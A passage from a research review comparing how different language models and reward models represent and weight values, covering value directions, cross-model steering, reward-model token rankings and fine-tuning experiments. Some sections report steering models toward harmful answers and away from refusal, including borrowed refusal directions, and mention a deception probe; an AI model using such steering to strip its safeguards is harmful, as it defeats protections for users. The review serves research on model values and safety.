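The researchers represented each value as a direction, calculated as a model's average activity on answers that support the value minus its average activity on answers that oppose it. Training a model on one value tended to strengthen other values with similar directions. The rank correlation between similarity and training effect was 0.45, compared with 0.05 when similarity was measured from the values' written descriptions. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because each pair of values has a single similarity score, but training on the first can affect the second differently than training on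 the second affects the first. A model's representations of values therefore help predict its preferences after training, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' tables of similarities between all 66 values. The tables correlated at 0.84 on average, which they call initial evidence for a value space shared between models. Averaging the correlations they list according to what differs between two tables gives a more detailed picture:

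| What differs | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model size | 0.90 |
| Model family, at similar size | 0.87 |
| Training method (DPO or SFT) | 0.86 |

Moving from Olmo to Qwen made no more difference than changing the training method for a single model.

The study covers only two model families, both transformers, and does not compare seeds. The models for the DPO runs had all trained on the same 19,748 instruction examples, which may have made them more alike. Its similarity table, like any other, does not show which values count for more.

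### Carrying a value from one model to another

A stronger test of a shared concept is to take its direction from one model and use it to steer another. Because the models have different coordinates, researchers first have to translate the direction. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this for Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same texts through two models and found the matrix T that best predicts the activity y in one from the activity x in the other, by minimising

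Σ |y_i − x_i T|²

Multiplying a direction by T then gives its counterpart in the other model. Averaged over the three models, the results for five of their eleven concepts were:

| Concept and measure | No steering | Model's own direction | Borrowed, map from the concept's own texts | Borrowed, map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness: harmful answers | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
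| Refusal: probability of the refusing option | 81% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Fairness: answers with gendered terms (lower is fairer) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Happiness: score out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear: score out of 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

A concept direction borrowed from another model seems to work as well as the receiving model's own when the map between them, T, is fitted to the same texts used to compute the direction, but this is weak evidence that the models share the concept. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, T can fit them exactly. A direction computed as a difference of averages then maps onto the receiving model's own direction, even if the two models have nothing in common.

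Maps fitted on texts about a different concept are a better test. With these maps, a direction borrowed from another model had about half the effect of the receiving model's own direction for harmfulness and two thirds for refusal, compared with 42% for happiness and 15% for fear. For fairness, the borrowed direction had a slightly larger effect than the model's own. These figures are rough because the scales differ and the researchers set the steering strength by hand for every concept here except refusal.

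Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe a direction by its cosines with a model's activity on 300 fixed reference prompts, much as Maiorca describes inputs by their angles to reference examples. This avoids fitting a map between models. They averaged these descriptions of the refusal directions in Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, then used the average to construct a refusal direction in Mistral-7B. Mistral gave safe answers 64% of the time when pushed hardest away from refusal along this direction, and 86% of the time when pushed hardest toward it. The share rose from 58% to 89% with Mistral's own refusal direction, and from 79% to 82% with a random one.

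The borrowed refusal direction therefore had 71% of the effect of Mistral's own. The figure was about 45% for positive sentiment and for anger as opposed to joy. In both studies, refusal transferred between models better than the emotions did. Neither study steered a model toward an object or a fact. Kim and Han did try mathematics, but strong steering in any direction, even a random one, ruined Mistral's accuracy.

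Other results are more fragmentary. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal direction transferred between two sizes of Gemma 2 works as well as one found in the receiving model itself, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports mostly similar success with transfers within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that, when transferred between families, ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one 82% of the time, even when the answer format also differs. Answer length may explain this result for one of the three families.

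One experiment involves a much larger difference in architecture. Masked diffusion models write by filling in blanks across a whole passage instead of adding one token after another. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal direction from such a model had no effect in other types of network. The two kinds of network may represent refusal differently, but a direction can also fail because it hasn't been translated from one model's representations to the other's. When Huang and colleagues moved directions between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 without translating them, the directions did no better than chance.

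### Values and facts on one scale

No study appears to have compared how similarly different models represent values and physical objects, using one metric for both. Kim and Han come closest, because they applied the same measure to contrasts about values and contrasts about knowledge. They compared the directions from five families, in terms of the 300 reference prompts. Gemma was an outlier on almost everything, so the table separates its pairs from the rest:

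| Contrast | Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Pairs with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxic comments against news | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Flattering against non-flattering answers | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Racial bias against none | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias against none | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics against other exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Factual questions against opinion surveys | 0.83 | −0.12 |
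| Science against non-science exam questions | 0.57 | −0.08 |

Among the four similar families, the five contrasts related to values average 0.80 and the three related to knowledge average 0.78, so there is no sign that models represent values less similarly than knowledge. The spread within each group is much larger than the difference between the two averages.

The comparison is still loose. Toxic comments differ from news in genre as much as in values, and none of the knowledge contrasts separates true statements from false ones. Kim and Han also chose the layer in each model that made the families most alike. Of their 300 reference prompts, 120 concern safety or toxicity, so the prompts may describe the safety and toxicity directions in more detail than the others.

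Scores from separate studies can't show whether models represent values as similarly as they represent objects and facts. For example, the average of 0.84 for Liu and colleagues' tables of values is lower than the rank correlations that Koepke and colleagues found for long descriptions of photographs, but higher than the one for short captions. The studies also used different models, and Liu and colleagues averaged over many answers for each value, which removes noise that a single caption retains.

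Research on people gives a reason to expect models to agree less about values than about objects. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews evidence that people differ more over abstract concepts than over concrete ones, perhaps because a shared world anchors the meaning of "dog" but not of "fairness". It also notes that such comparisons may partly reflect how fine-grained the measure is in each domain. The pattern may not carry over to language models, since a model trained only on text learns about both dogs and fairness from words.

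### Whether shared words explain the agreement

Moral texts have a distinctive vocabulary, so two models could agree about them just by recognising words such as "betrayed" and "cruel", just as untrained transformers probably look alike because of the wording of the questions. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines this in OLMo-2 1B. Early in training, probes could detect morally loaded words before they could detect moral meanings that depend on how words combine, but the finished model represented those meanings too. The clearest test used pairs of sentences with the same components in swapped roles, such as "the guard protected the child from the thief" and "the guard protected the thief from the child". A classifier given only the words was right 57% of the time, compared with 85% for a probe of the model's activity.

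So at least one model encodes more than moral vocabulary. Whether different models would still agree on sentences with swapped roles is unknown, because the studies that compare models did not use such sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that wording alone barely beats chance at separating true from false statements in most of the usual datasets. Wording is more informative in moral texts, so models could appear more similar on moral material than on factual material without sharing more of its meaning.

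Shared vocabulary complicates a comparison of architectures trained on the same text, but it is also part of the explanation for any similarity in how they represent values. Huh and colleagues' argument about co-occurrence applies to moral words too. Opposites such as "care" and "harm" may often appear near each other, which may be why so many models in Li and colleagues' study failed to separate virtues from their opposites. Reblitz-Richardson likewise attributes the pairing of care with sanctity to the corpus, since both concern protecting something vulnerable.

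## Reward models trained on the same human judgements

Probes and steering show which values a network encodes, but only indirectly how much weight each one carries. Reward models make that weight easier to study because they score every answer. If two reward models learn from the same human comparisons but start from different language models, any systematic difference in their scores must come from the base models. This design holds the preference data and usually the training method fixed, but architecture, pretraining data, tokenizer and earlier fine-tuning still vary together.

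### What the comparisons change

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already follow instructions. They replace the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a reward head that turns the network's activity at the last token into a single number. The head's parameters start out random, and the rest are copied from the language model.

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

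loss = −log P(preferred answer wins) = log(1 + e^−lead)

The lead is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. A lead of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a lead of 1 gives 0.31 and a lead of 3 gives 0.05. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the preferred answer. This strength falls from 0.50 to 0.27 to 0.05 over the same leads, so comparisons the model already gets right by a wide margin change it very little. If the base model leans toward freedom or love without this causing errors on the training pairs, the loss does little to remove that leaning.

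Training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the scores for each question can therefore shift by a different constant, so scores are comparable only among answers to the same question.

### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a method called exhaustive token search, which works as follows:

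1. Choose a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model one token from its vocabulary as the complete answer, and record the score.
3. Repeat this for every other token, of which Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 2 about 256,000.
4. Sort the tokens by score.
5. To compare models with different tokenizers, keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain and compare their ranks.

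The researchers applied this to ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the better answer. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. The best-known result comes from two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma 2 2B scored "LOVE" highest, with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

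The contrast is smaller in the scores. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is a predicted chance of only 53% that a person would prefer "freedom". The gap was larger in the Gemma-based model. No form of "freedom" was among its top 20 tokens, so "LOVE" scored at least 0.7 points higher, or odds of about 2:1.

The Gemma-based model gave its lowest rankings mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. But both also gave very low scores to some ordinary terms for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these terms appear mostly in rejected answers in the preference data. If so, the two models share this flaw because they learned from similar judgements.

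The contrast between love and freedom was harder to find when the question was worded differently. The researchers took about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where users vote on which of two items ranks higher, and asked the ten reward models which was the greatest ever. "Unconditional love" came first for five of them, at least three of which were based on Llama. Another Llama-based model put "Sports bra" first. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.55). A reward model's ranking matched that of the website's users on about 65% of pairs (0.29), though the users also saw pictures and are not a representative sample.

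### Agency and communion

The follow-up study by Christian and colleagues, published in 2026, examined two categories from psychology instead of individual words. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers took nouns for each category from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated, then put 54 questions to the same ten reward models. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small variations in wording.

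The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "best" questions. The pattern reversed for "worst" questions, whereas a model that simply gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly for both kinds of question.

The group averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If ranks follow a bell curve, an agency ranking picked at random from the Llama group would be higher than one from the Gemma group about 61% of the time. The Llama group favours agency only relative to the Gemma group, as both groups favour communion at the very top of their rankings. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 and 0.

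Christian and colleagues also tested words for the five moral foundations. On "best" questions, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on "worst" questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so the difference may reflect how the models score those words in general rather than how they value what the words mean.

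Model size could also explain part of the difference between the groups in the survey, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. The developers used different preference data and training methods too, but three of the five built models on both bases, which makes it less likely that their methods explain the whole gap. The 54 questions are two questions in many wordings, so they show that the result is robust to phrasing but provide little evidence about other situations.

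The second study repeats a widely quoted figure from the first, that 27% of the variance in how models ranked tokens could be attributed to the base model. That figure comes from an analysis with the base model as the only explanation. When Christian and colleagues added each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard in 2025, the coefficient for the base model was only 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard place. But the two explanations overlap, because the three large Gemma-based models held places 2, 3 and 5 and all the Llama-based ones fell between 10 and 20. Ten models are too few to separate their effects, so the base model's true share could be well below 27%.

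### Tracing the difference to pretraining

To check whether the reward models inherited these leanings from the language models they started from, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 questions. The instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models. So did the versions that had only been pretrained, which means the difference existed before instruction tuning.

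The researchers also wanted to find the largest differences between the two models without choosing the words in advance. The natural measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which the theory of preference optimisation treats as an implicit reward. In practice, the ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. To avoid this, the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities and called the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

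score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 10% | 60% | 1.79 | 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | 0.40 × −1.10 = −0.44 |
| Stray code symbol | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | about 0.000000003 |

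The unweighted ratio would put the code symbol far ahead of "Freedom", although neither model would ever give the symbol as an answer. The weighting makes the symbol's score negligible. To test the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score identified those words when they compared the copy with the original.

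On the real instruction-tuned models, the measure gave "Freedom" the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens (0.50) and "Love" the second lowest (−0.39). "That" had the second-highest score and the symbol for bold text had the lowest, so the measure also reflects how each model tends to begin an answer. Several other high-scoring tokens were fragments such as "Lib" and "Har", which could be the beginnings of longer words. Words are even harder to compare when one tokenizer keeps a word whole and the other splits it.

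The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs, covering Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap mostly widened with model size. The contrast is therefore probably not specific to two small models. The 21 results are not independent, though, because models in the same family are trained in much the same way.

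Pretraining may also influence reward models in a simpler way, through word frequency. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that more common words tended to get higher scores. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. A word's frequency should not affect whether people prefer it as an answer, so the researchers suggest that word frequencies from pretraining affect the scores. But some tendencies of the base models disappear in later training. "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most likely answers to the "greatest thing" question in pretrained Gemma models, but not in the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models.

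### How much preference data narrows the gap

To keep the preference data the same, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings, for two passes through the data. They used Skywork v0.2, which has about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

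They saved each Skywork model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on every saved copy. The Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based one throughout, but the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. Training on the same judgements moved the two models toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

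The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every comparison once, and the gap remained. It did not close during the rest of the first pass or a full second pass, as one would expect if the preferred response in most pairs already scored well above the other. Christian and colleagues note that Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models.

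The other runs tested whether more data would help:

| Base models compared | Preference data | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 comparisons | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower, but remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | Over 630,000, then Skywork | Remains |

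The researchers conclude that reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. It is hard to say how far this number generalises, because runs with more data also trained for longer. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so the run with 13,000 comparisons had about 1,600 training steps and the one with 106,000 had about 13,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra data or the extra training reduced the difference.

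The number of comparisons needed also depends on the base models. Reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than those based on Gemma, and training on Skywork did not narrow Qwen's gap and may have widened it. So 100,000 comparisons were roughly enough for one pair of models and one pair of values, but other combinations may need far more.

Another problem is that the researchers didn't compare seeds. They fixed the random seeds so that others could reproduce their runs, so nobody knows how much the gap would vary if only the seed changed. It could vary a lot, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models often disagreed when only their pretraining seeds differed. The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues optimised a language model against one of the reward models.

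The direction of the difference between Llama and Gemma is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurs across models of many sizes and across reward models from several developers. But chance could easily affect the size of the gap in a single run, and therefore the threshold of 100,000. No replication or rebuttal of the experiment appears to have come out since January 2026.

### Why regularisation may preserve the gap

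The reward models in the last row of the table come from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. So do the two models behind the original contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom". The researchers were trying to solve a different problem. A reward head starts out random, so the first training steps can distort useful features that the network learned in pretraining. To prevent this, they kept the original layer for predicting text alongside the new reward head and trained both at once:

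total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss trains the network to give a high probability to the preferred answers, so the network's internal activity has to remain useful for writing text as well as scoring it.

The method improved reward models most on unfamiliar material. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on comparisons like those in training, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the base model and training only a new head gave much lower accuracy on the two tests, 63.8% and 66.4%, so a good reward model has to change the pretrained features somewhat.

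If regularisation works by preserving pretrained features, it may also preserve a leaning toward freedom or love. That would explain why the gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. Developers would then face a trade-off, because the features that help a reward model judge unfamiliar answers could also carry the base model's values.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The text loss trains both networks to produce the same preferred answers, which should make them more alike. These models were also trained on different data from Christian and colleagues' models, and had a final round of ordinary training on Skywork. Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments are needed to test the explanation. The simplest would be to train Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, each with and without the text loss.

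Their own method may have had a milder version of the same effect. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the parameters might have closed the gap sooner.

### Which part of the base model matters

None of these experiments isolates architecture, and the base models are all transformers. Christian and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, and their evidence shows that the pretrained models already had it. But a network's architecture affects what it learns in pretraining, so comparing pretrained models from different developers can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

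Reward models can differ even when their architecture and pretraining data are identical. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained in a controlled setup on several base models and two preference datasets. Two of the base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, come from the same pretrained network and differ only in their later training. The reward models built on them still had different strengths, which they seem to have inherited from that later training, though this result concerns skills rather than values.

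The opposite test would keep the training text fixed and change the architecture. Building reward models on Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, with the same comparisons and several seeds for each, would come close to this. If the two ranked agency and communion words similarly, the gap between Llama and Gemma would more likely be due to data than to architecture.

Single-token answers would be a weak basis for such a test. People rarely want one-word answers, and a model's ranking of "freedom" and "love" may not predict how it scores a page of advice to someone choosing between a career and a family. Christian and colleagues cite their earlier searches for high-scoring longer answers as evidence that the results generalise. Those searches found phrases about love, but the two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based reward model, so they can't show that Llama and Gemma still differ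 on longer answers.

### Style and skill

Studies of full-length answers mostly concern style and accuracy, and they find that both the data and the base model influence a reward model's preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which shared one training pipeline but had different base models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers gave each model mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer padded to more than twice the length. Padding made an older reward model much more likely to choose the correct answer, but made several newer ones less likely to choose it.

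The researchers report that the direction and strength of this length bias vary by architecture. The change in direction seems more likely to come from the data, since the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected. All five models shared other biases. For example, each preferred a wrong answer stated flatly over the same answer with an expression of doubt.

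The same comparisons can also affect different base models differently. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measured how much each comparison in Skywork v0.2 contributed to the stylistic biases of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then gave each comparison more or less weight accordingly. The new weights raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five seeds, on questions where the worse answer had the more appealing style. The same weights reduced bias in reward models based on Gemma 2 2B and 27B, but worked only partially for Llama 3.1 8B. A correction made only to the data may therefore need adjusting for each model family.

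Whether the data or the base model matters more depends on the skill. In the controlled experiments in *RewardBench 2*, the Skywork data helped most with safety and the Tülu data with factual accuracy, regardless of the base model. In mathematics the base model mattered far more, and reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed ones based on Llama models ten times their size.

The researchers then used 17 of their reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO. Reward models with the same starting point as the language model raised its average score on nine tasks from 54 to about 60, even when their own benchmark scores differed considerably. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct often produced no improvement, although some had the highest benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share an architecture, a tokenizer and a pretrained ancestor, so a difference in fine-tuning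 alone can make a reward model with a high benchmark score work poorly in PPO training.

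## Chat models fine-tuned on the same data

Four experiments fine-tuned different base models on identical data and compared the answers of the resulting chat models. Two found that the base model mattered more than the data, and the other two suggest that the data mattered more. In all four, the base models differed in pretraining text and tokenizer as well as architecture, so none of the experiments isolates the effect of architecture.

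### Swapping instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with several turns. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers.

Each bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, one version asks a manager what share of a budget to set aside, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the irrelevant number raises the answer, the score is positive. A model's 32 scores form its bias pattern, and the researchers measured how far apart the patterns were.

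They then grouped the models either by base model or by instruction data and asked which grouping was tighter. For each model, let a be its average distance to the models in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The silhouette score is the average over all models of

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and well separated, and close to 0 if the grouping is arbitrary.

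| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores for single scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Grouping the models by base model scored clearly higher than grouping them by data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, 11% less than the 1.33 between models with different bases. For instruction data the difference was 4%. So two models with the same base can still have quite different bias patterns. The data also had some effect, since grouping by data did better than chance on the more detailed scores.

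The biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the pretrained models scored about zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). The versions their developers had fine-tuned scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most models kept the direction associated with their base, so the direction of the bias depended largely on the base model.

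The team repeated the analysis on public versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. These models also grouped by base model, even though the architectures of Llama 2 and Mistral differ only in details, so the base model can matter without a large difference in architecture. Both use a single stack of layers to process the question and generate the answer, as OLMo does, whereas T5 uses a separate part of the network for each.

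The experiment may understate the effect of the data. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Averaged over seeds, their models' bias scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own versions. The experiment also measured cognitive biases rather than values. Being swayed by an irrelevant number, for example, is a kind of inconsistency and doesn't show what a model favours.

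### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing value weighting in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They measured how much weight a model gives to being informative when the truth would hurt someone's feelings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness), using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total.

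The test consists of short stories. Someone bakes a cake, for example, and asks an expert how it tasted. The story gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars. The model then picks what the expert would say from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It gives each possible remark a utility:

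U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

The three ω's are the speaker's weights. U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true number of stars. U_soc is the number of stars the listener will infer on average, because a high rating is pleasant to hear. The speaker also wants to appear to have a certain balance, φ, between informing and pleasing, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. U_pre is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers that balance. The speaker chooses each remark with a probability proportional to e^(αU), so a higher α makes the speaker choose the remark with the highest U more often.

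Here is an invented example for a cake that deserved one star, leaving out the third term:

| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the listener infers one star | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| Stars the listener infers on average | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Utility with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness | **0.06** | −0.52 | −2.88 |
| Utility with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.63 | **0.84** | 0.56 |
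| Utility with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.52 | **2.28** |

All three speakers know that the cake was awful and understand the words in the same way, so they say different things only because their weights differ. The researchers estimated these weights from the models' choices. They also asked each model separately whether someone with a given opinion thought the cake was, say, good, so that a model with an unusual idea of what "not amazing" means would not be mistaken for a kinder one. Few studies of preferences separate them from beliefs this carefully.

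With both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen put more weight on information and less on its image than Llama did, and generally put a little less on kindness. The datasets shifted both models in the expected directions, UltraFeedback toward information and HH-RLHF toward kindness, but did not make them converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the gap between the models persisted afterward, much as it did between reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

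The exception was φ. Under PPO it ended at about 0.7 for both base models and both datasets, while under DPO it rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. (For people asked to be informative, φ was 0.49 on a slightly different version of the task.) The convergence under PPO may be because all the runs used one reward model, trained on parts of both datasets, and so were optimized for much the same target. But φ is also the hardest parameter to interpret, because it influences choices only through the third term. If a model gives that term little weight, φ is hard to infer from its choices.

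I would put less trust in the cause of the gap than in the gap itself.

The developers had already instruction-tuned both base models, so the difference could come from that stage rather than pretraining. The researchers trained for only one pass through the data, and their error bars cover three wordings of the stories, not repeated runs with new seeds.

### Stances on political topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the political stances of four models through fine-tuning. The models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, had only been pretrained at the start. Each model answered 550 questions from PRISM five times, covering 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements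 and agreed with 92%.

In the first stage, SFT, each model trained on one of two instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and 72% of its examples on these topics are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its examples on these topics are supportive. The models' answers shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive one by 15. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, so a neutral answer doesn't necessarily express a balanced view.

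Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that this was because the preferred and rejected answers in the data usually take the same stance and differ in style. They call the drift "minimal", which slightly understates it. In the UltraFeedback runs, support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

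To see what preference data can do when they do contain a contrast, the team had a larger Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. PPO still barely moved the models, at least after SFT on WildChat. DPO moved them a lot, but not equally. Averaging the published changes over the 11 topics gives:

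| Stance that DPO rewarded | Rise in that stance, Llama 3B | Rise in that stance, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 42 points | 44 points |
| Opposition | 49 points | 23 points |

The two models moved by similar amounts on 8 of the 11 topics when DPO rewarded support, but Llama moved further on all 11 when DPO rewarded opposition. On climate action, Llama's opposition rose by 57 points and Qwen's by 8. Qwen's support fell substantially, but most of that shift was towards neutrality.

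The two models may have started with different odds of opposition, and identical rewards should multiply those odds by the same factor. If opposition had a probability of 5% in Llama and 1% in Qwen, multiplying the odds by 20 would raise it to 51% in Llama but only 17% in Qwen. Both models had already gone through SFT on the same WildChat data, so such a difference would have to have survived that training.

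Only the WildChat runs can be used for this comparison, because the paper gives identical changes for Llama and Qwen on Alpaca, presumably a copying error. The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so part of the asymmetry could be due to chance, although chance would rarely produce a difference in the same direction on all 11 topics.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The most systematic experiment is in Liu, Xu and colleagues' *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They took American survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups fall on opposite sides. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half the questions for training, each in 25 paraphrases, and the other half only for testing. For party, there were 100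 training questions and 100 test questions.

The researchers then made 11 versions of the training data for each pair of groups, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, in five ways. They used SFT alone or followed it with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the batch average.

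The outcome is an agreement score:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the data's partisan mix. After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama agreed with Democrats 72% of the time, and with 40% Democratic answers it agreed 26% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this exaggeration "amplification". It partly comes from recording only each model's most likely answer, because a model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would be recorded as choosing it every time. Amplification was smaller but still present when the researchers used the full probabilities.

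Averaged over the three pairs of groups, amplification on covered questions was, in percentage points:

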